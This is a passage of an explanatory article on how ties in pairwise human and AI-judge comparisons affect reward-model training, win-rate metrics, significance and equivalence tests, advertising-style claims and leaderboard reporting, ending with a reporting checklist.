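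4. If raters used a graded scale, try symmetric learned thresholds, which include the tie as the middle grade. Use soft labels or a fixed margin as the comparison.
5. Test every version on held-out pairs. Report accuracy on the clear pairs and the spread of scores on the tied ones, relative to the clear ones.
6. Train the AI system on the two most promising reward models and have people compare the results. Two reward models with the same accuracy can produce systems of different quality.

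If fewer than about one pair in twenty is a tie, the developer can usually just drop the ties. The reward model would learn little from them under any loss function, and the money is better spent on new prompts.

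## Testing and reporting a win

In the running example, a team has 70 judgments for A, 50 for B and 80 ties. It could publish any of these figures without misstating a single count:

| Measure | Calculation for A | A | B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Win rate, ties dropped | 70/120 | 58% | 42% |
| Win rate, ties as half wins | (70 + 40)/200 | 55% | 45% |
| Win rate, all judgments | 70/200 | 35% | 25% |
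| Wins or ties | (70 + 80)/200 | 75% | 65% |
| Net preference | (70 − 50)/200 | +10 points | −10 points |

The 58% is based only on judgments in which the rater named a winner. The 55% counts each tie as half a win for each system. The 35% is the share of all judgments that favoured A, and readers who assume that anything under 50% is a loss will misread it.

"A wins or ties 75% of the time" is the most flattering and least informative way to report this result, because B also wins or ties 65% of the time. With ties on 40% of judgments, two equally good systems would each win or tie 70% of the time, so A is only five points above an even result.

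Each measure depends differently on the tie rate, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable. If w is the share of decisive judgments that A wins and t is the share of ties, then

win rate with half wins = ½ + (1 − t)(w − ½)

win rate over all judgments = (1 − t)w

wins or ties = (1 − t)w + t

net preference = (1 − t)(2w − 1)

Two papers with exactly the same votes could report different win rates, such as 58% with ties dropped and 55% with ties halved, so the higher figure need not mean that a system did better. A reader who knows t and how ties were counted can convert one figure into the other, but can't convert a bare "win rate of 58%".

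Two papers that use the same measure can get different results because one collected more ties. In Soumik's experiment, AI judges comparing the same 400 pairs declared ties 32.8% of the time with a minimal prompt and 12.5% with a detailed one. If the systems had been equally good, each would have won or tied 66% of the time with the first prompt and 56% with the second. A developer could therefore raise its win-or-tie rate by ten points by changing the judge's instructions, without changing its own system.

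### Testing whether A leads

The simplest test drops the ties and asks how often 120 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 50:

z = (70 − 50)/√120 = 1.83, p = 0.07

An exact binomial calculation gives 0.08. Either way, the lead falls short of the usual 5% level.

A team that halves the ties might instead treat A's 110 points as 110 wins in 200 coin tosses:

z = (110 − 100)/√(200/4) = 1.41, p = 0.16

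This overstates the variance, because a tie always adds half a point. The correct variance is 120/4 = 30, not 50, which again gives z = 10/√30 ≈ 1.83.

Net preference is more useful for reporting because it comes with an interval that shows how large the lead might be. Baumgardner and Tatham give its variance when all three outcomes are kept, which makes the standard error

√([P_A + P_B − (P_A − P_B)²]/(n − 1)) = √((0.60 − 0.01)/199) = 5.4 points

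The 95% interval for A's net preference therefore runs from about −1 to 21 points. A may be slightly less popular than B, or it may lead by a fifth of all judgments. (These calculations assume 200 independent judgments, and repeated raters or prompts would widen every interval.)

Whether 0.07 counts as a failure also depends on the question the team set out to answer. If only a win for A would matter, a one-sided test gives p = 0.03, and A's lead is significant. ASTM's 2024 preference standard allows one-sided tests of superiority, for instance when a new product faces an established competitor. But a team that chooses the one-sided test after seeing A ahead has in effect tested both directions, and its chance of a false positive is 10% instead of 5%. If the team didn't write down its plan beforehand, readers should use 0.07.

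A statistically significant lead can also be trivial. With 700 wins for A, 500 for B and 80,000 ties, z is 5.8, so A's lead is almost certainly not due to chance, but its net preference is only a quarter of a percentage point.

### The dispute over ties in the sign test

Statisticians call the coin-toss calculation a sign test, since it uses only the direction of each difference. They have disagreed for decades about what to do with differences of zero. Here are the main proposals, applied to the running example:

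| Treatment of the 80 ties | Votes for A | z | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop them | 70 of 120 | 1.83 | 0.07 |
| Split evenly, as if real votes | 110 of 200 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| Split in proportion, as if real votes | 116.7 of 200 | 2.36 | 0.02 |
| Toss a coin for each | about 110 of 200 | about 1.4 | varies |
| Count them all against A | 70 of 200 | −4.24 | no evidence for A |

Counting ties against A has a textbook rationale. Bath MASH's *The sign test for paired data* describes counting them in favour of the null hypothesis because equal scores give no reason for a change. That is reasonable for someone who will switch to A only if most people would be better off, but it can easily miss a preference for A over B. If 40 raters preferred A, none preferred B and 60 recorded a tie, A would have 40 votes out of 100 and the test would provide no evidence in its favour.

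Tossing a coin for each tie keeps the false positive rate correct, since the tosses are fair, but it adds noise that makes real differences harder to detect. It also lets two teams with identical data reach different conclusions. In the running example, the tosses alone would make A's lead significant about 22% of the time. The proportional split makes the lead look more certain than it is, as it did for the Vienna students.

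Dropping ties has its own problem when a team wants a confidence interval as well as a test. In *Another Look at the Sign Test When Ties are Present*, Emerson and Simon (1979) built confidence intervals from all the values that a sign test doesn't reject, and found that different treatments of ties can lead to unusual intervals.

In an invented example, 100 raters score A's lead over B, and 15 give +1, 5 give −1 and 80 give 0. With ties dropped, the test rejects a typical lead of zero (15 to 5, p = 0.04). It also rejects every value above zero, because at least 85 scores lie below it, and every value below zero, because at least 95 lie above it. The interval consists of the values the test doesn't reject, so it is empty. Splitting the ties evenly instead gives an interval that contains only zero.

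The apparent contradiction comes from treating two questions as one. The typical rater in this example has no preference, so the median lead is zero, but more raters prefer A than prefer B. Dropping the ties tests only the second statement. That is usually what people comparing AI systems want to know, so dropping ties is the right test of direction. It is a poor summary of the size of the lead, so the team should report net preference beside it.

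### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Suppose the team uses the two-sided test, gets p = 0.07 and announces that A and B perform equally well. The interval from −1 to 21 points doesn't support this claim, since it includes leads most developers would care about. ASTM warns that failing to show a difference in preference doesn't necessarily mean two products are similar. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered rather than inconclusive, which makes it clear that more judgments might settle it.

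To support a claim of equality, a team has to choose the largest difference it considers unimportant and show that the true difference is smaller. Suppose it chooses 15 points of net preference in either direction. An equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a lead of 15 points or more for A and one to rule out such a lead for B. Both leads are ruled out at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies between −15 and 15.

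In the running example, the 90% interval is 10 ± 1.645 × 5.4, or about 1 to 19 points. B is clearly not 15 points ahead, but A could be (p = 0.18 for that half of the test). The data therefore support neither a win by the two-sided test nor equivalence. The team can accurately report that A may be somewhat better, by an unknown amount.

If 40% of judgments are ties and the two systems are equally preferred, the team would need about 290 independent judgments for a 90% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 15 points. A margin of 10 points would require about 650. The running example would pass with a margin of 20 points, so the team may be tempted to widen the margin after seeing the interval.

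A company replacing its model with a cheaper one has an easier task, because it only has to show that users don't like the replacement much less. It needs a non-inferiority test, which has a margin on one side only. ASTM gives a 45:55 split against the new product, or −10 points of net preference, as a possible margin. A would pass easily as the replacement, because the lower end of its 90% interval is +1. B would fail, because its interval runs from −19 to −1 and so extends below −10. If users like the two systems equally, the test needs about 510 judgments for 90% power, while an equivalence test with the same margin needs 650.

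ASTM's 2012 edition let a company claim parity, meaning no preference, from a non-significant result if it had recruited enough people to make missing a meaningful preference unlikely. Common risk levels were 5% for missing such a preference and 20% for finding one that didn't exist. This approach is defensible if the company sticks to its plan, but it is easy to abuse because a careless test is more likely than a careful one to produce a non-significant result. The 2024 edition instead requires the company to disprove the assumption that the new product is substantially worse, so a small or noisy test makes the claim harder to support.

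Users may misread a successful equivalence test, because two systems can pass it even when every rater has a preference. If 250 raters prefer A, 250 prefer B and nobody reports a tie, net preference is zero and its 90% interval is about ±7 points, so the systems are equivalent within 15 points. To find out whether people notice a difference, the team needs a discrimination test or a comparison of its tie rate with an identicality norm.

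### What advertisers may claim

Advertisers have argued over these distinctions for longer than AI developers have, and competitors' lawyers check their claims. ASTM's 2022 guide to sensory claims sorts comparative claims into three types. A superiority claim is that a product is better or preferred, as in "our product tastes better than brand X". An equivalence, or parity, claim is that two products are equal for practical purposes, as in "tastes as good as brand X". An unsurpassed claim is that no rival is better, as in "no other product is better than our product".

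Under the guide's methods, any result that supports a superiority or equivalence claim also supports an unsurpassed claim. An advertiser can therefore test the unsurpassed claim first and, if it succeeds, test for superiority at the same significance level without correcting for testing twice. Unsurpassed claims may also need fewer people. An AI developer could likewise test first whether its model is no more than 10 points behind a rival, and then whether it is ahead. With the strict two-sided interval of −1 to 21, A passes the first test and fails the second.

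Ties complicate all three types of claim. Castura notes that successive editions of the guide have converted the three outcomes into two for each type, so that advertisers could use a binomial test. Each conversion depends on assumptions about what "no preference" means, and one that suits one type of claim can invalidate another.

An advertiser claiming that its product is unsurpassed might count every tie in its own favour, reasoning that people with no preference don't think the rival is better. In the running example, 150 of 200 raters didn't prefer B and 130 didn't prefer A, so both products would have an overwhelming case. With enough ties, any product could claim to be unsurpassed by any other, even while losing among people with a preference. If ties instead count against the advertiser in a superiority claim, more than half of all raters must prefer its product, and only 35% prefer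 A.

Much of the difficulty comes from how the claim is worded. "More people prefer A than B" is a claim about net preference. "Most people prefer A" is a claim about all judgments, and it is false here even if A's lead is real. "People prefer A to B" could mean either. ASTM tells advertisers to write down the exact claim before testing, and teams that publish AI results would benefit from doing the same. ASTM's 2025 edition has separate statistical sections for the three kinds of claim.

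In the United States, companies often take these disputes to the National Advertising Division, an investigative body the advertising industry runs to regulate itself. One case involved a "no preference" option. MOM Brands, which makes Malt-O-Meal cereals, advertised its Fruity Dyno-Bites as a "National Taste Test WINNER" over Post's Fruity Pebbles and made similar claims for other cereals. Post challenged the claims, relying on ASTM's guide, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2014).

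One argument was about how the survey had offered the "no preference" option. According to the legal news site JD Supra, MOM replied that the questions didn't need to mention the option because it appeared among the answers to every question. But tasters feel pressure to find a preference, and a question that asks only "Which do you prefer?" adds to that pressure even if "no preference" is listed as an answer.

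The division found the survey too unreliable to support the taste claims, but ties don't seem to have been the deciding factor. Loeb & Loeb report that the division's two main objections were about who was surveyed and the number of test locations. MOM had tested people who buy the cereal, who aren't always the people who eat it. The National Advertising Division's *NAD Recommends MOM Brands Discontinue Taste-Test Claims Challenged by Post* (2014) records that MOM appealed and later withdrew the appeal.

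An AI company could make the same mistake by having the managers who choose an office assistant judge it for the staff who will use it. It could also sample too narrowly, for example by drawing every prompt from one product. ASTM's guide gives the example of testing a national claim in eight cities across four regions, with 40 to 60 people in each.

Advertisers sometimes win. The National Advertising Division upheld the claim that consumers prefer the taste of one Ragú pasta sauce to its Prego rival (*NAD Finds Mizkan Can Support Consumer Preference Claim*, 2017). Campbell, which makes Prego, had run its own taste test. The test showed parity, according to the legal site Mondaq (2017), but the division considered its sample too restrictive.

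Conflicting tests like these needn't mean either side cheated. Suppose one sauce has a true net preference of 15 points, 40% of answers are ties, and two companies each test 200 people. About a third of the time, one company will find a significant preference and the other won't. The second company will have failed to confirm a win, which is much weaker than showing that the sauces are equal.

ASTM also says that an advertiser should name the brands it beat unless the brands tested, including its own, make up at least 85% of the national market. A claim such as "preferred over other leading models" would rarely meet that rule. The guide also says that a product tested before it goes on sale should be representative of commercial production. For AI, that means testing the version people will get, with the same settings and system instructions.

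### Recomputing published AI results

Some AI studies hide ties by giving raters no way to record them. In the 2026 study of short stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, for example, GPT-5 won 62.9% of the forced choices. The table shows how the same readers might have answered with a no-preference option, assuming that those without a preference had split their forced choices evenly.

| Readers with no preference | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, all judgments | Wins or ties | Net preference |
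|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 63% | 63% | 63% | +26 |
| 20% | 66% | 53% | 73% | +26 |
| 40% | 71% | 43% | 83% | +26 |

Three of the four figures change greatly, but net preference stays the same because evenly split guesses cancel out. This makes it the best measure for comparing a forced-choice study with one that allowed ties, as long as guesses do split evenly. The study's published interval, converted to net preference, runs from −9 to +62 points.

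Lee (2026) drops ties and says so, which lets readers add them back. When two Arena models are at the edge of Lee's close group, the stronger one wins 60% of decisive votes. Ties made up 21.1% of votes in that group. At that tie rate, the stronger model wins 47% of all votes, loses 32% and ties the rest. Its score is 58% if ties count as half wins, and its net preference is 16 points. A press release could accurately report either that the model won 60% of decisive votes or that it won fewer than half of all votes.

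Zhong and colleagues' 2026 ranking of AI models by their hypotheses counts a tie as a failure to win. If about 16% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's comparisons had no winner, the average share, its win rate of 71.3% would rise to 85% if ties were dropped and 79% if each tie counted as half a win. The true figures could easily be lower, since a strong model may tie less often than average.

Sonnet's place behind Claude Opus 4.6, which won 71.4%, is even more fragile. The gap is a tenth of a percentage point, so if Sonnet tied on just 0.3 points more of its comparisons than Opus did, counting each tie as half a win would put Sonnet ahead. Readers can't rank two models on win rates this close unless the tie rates are reported next to them.

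### Publishing only the best of several variants

A correctly calculated result can still mislead if it is the best of many. Suppose a team builds ten variants of a system, all exactly as good as B, and collects 120 decisive judgments on each. The chance that at least one of them wins 70 or more is about one in three. If the team reports only that variant's result, readers will see a win rate of at least 58% and won't know about the other nine variants.

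*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of Arena, reported that a few companies could test several unreleased variants on the site, release the one they liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. Its most extreme example was Meta, which tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper called for a limit on private tests and an end to withdrawing scores.

LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, replied that any developer could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also argued that publishing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense, because nobody else could check them.

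The practice inflates a score more when each variant has fewer votes. With 1,000 decisive votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. So if all 27 variants were equally good and had 1,000 such votes each, the top one would look about 22 points better than it was.

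New votes shrink that error. If the chosen variant collects 9,000 more votes, the inflation falls to about two points if the site pools all the votes, and disappears if it counts only the new ones. Selection therefore does the most harm in the first days after a release, when a model has few new votes and the most publicity.

Variants also differ in quality, which is the best argument on LMArena's side. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of the 27 would then score about 30 points above the average variant, and about 13 of those points would be real. Choosing it gives Arena's voters a model they like better. Other users may not prefer it, because 27 tries make it easy to find a variant that suits Arena's voters in particular, such as one with longer answers or friendlier formatting, and new votes from the same crowd can't show whether other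 users agree.

The reply about fairness between companies doesn't solve the reader's problem. If every developer could test 27 variants, the contest would be fair, but all the early scores would be too high. A site can publish the number of variants tested without naming or scoring any of them, and readers could then discount a new model's first results accordingly.

Under ASTM's guide for advertisers, a company that tests several claims and intends to publish whichever ones succeed must use a stricter significance level for each. For ten variants, the simplest correction divides 5% by ten, so the best variant would need p below 0.005. If the company will publish only when every test succeeds, it needs no correction. Under the guide, tests of claims are also confirmatory rather than exploratory, and the company should choose any subgroups beforehand. An AI team can follow the same logic more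 easily by picking its favourite variant on one set of judgments and reporting its win rate on a new set.

Undisclosed choices in the analysis do the same kind of harm on a smaller scale. A team with the running example's data could try all the treatments of ties, find that the proportional split gives p = 0.02, and publish only that result. It could also try several AI judges or search the prompt categories for one where A wins. Deciding how to treat ties before collecting the votes takes no extra work.

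### A reporting checklist

1. Give the numbers of wins, losses and ties, with "both are bad" votes listed separately. Quote the question and the answers that raters could choose.
2. State the denominator of any win rate and how it treats ties. If the headline is "wins or ties", give the other system's figure as well.
3. Report net preference with a 95% interval that allows for repeated raters and prompts, and state how many there were of each.
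4. Say whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. Claim equality only after an equivalence test, and give the margin and the reason for it.
5. Describe the raters and the users they stand for, and name the exact versions of the systems. For AI judges, report reversals separately from ties.
6. Disclose how many variants, judges and subgroups the team tried, and which choices it made before seeing the votes.

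For the running example, a short report could read: "Of 200 judgments, 70 favoured A, 50 favoured B and 80 were ties. A's net preference was 10 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 21. This interval is too wide to show either that A is better or that the two are within 15 points of each other."
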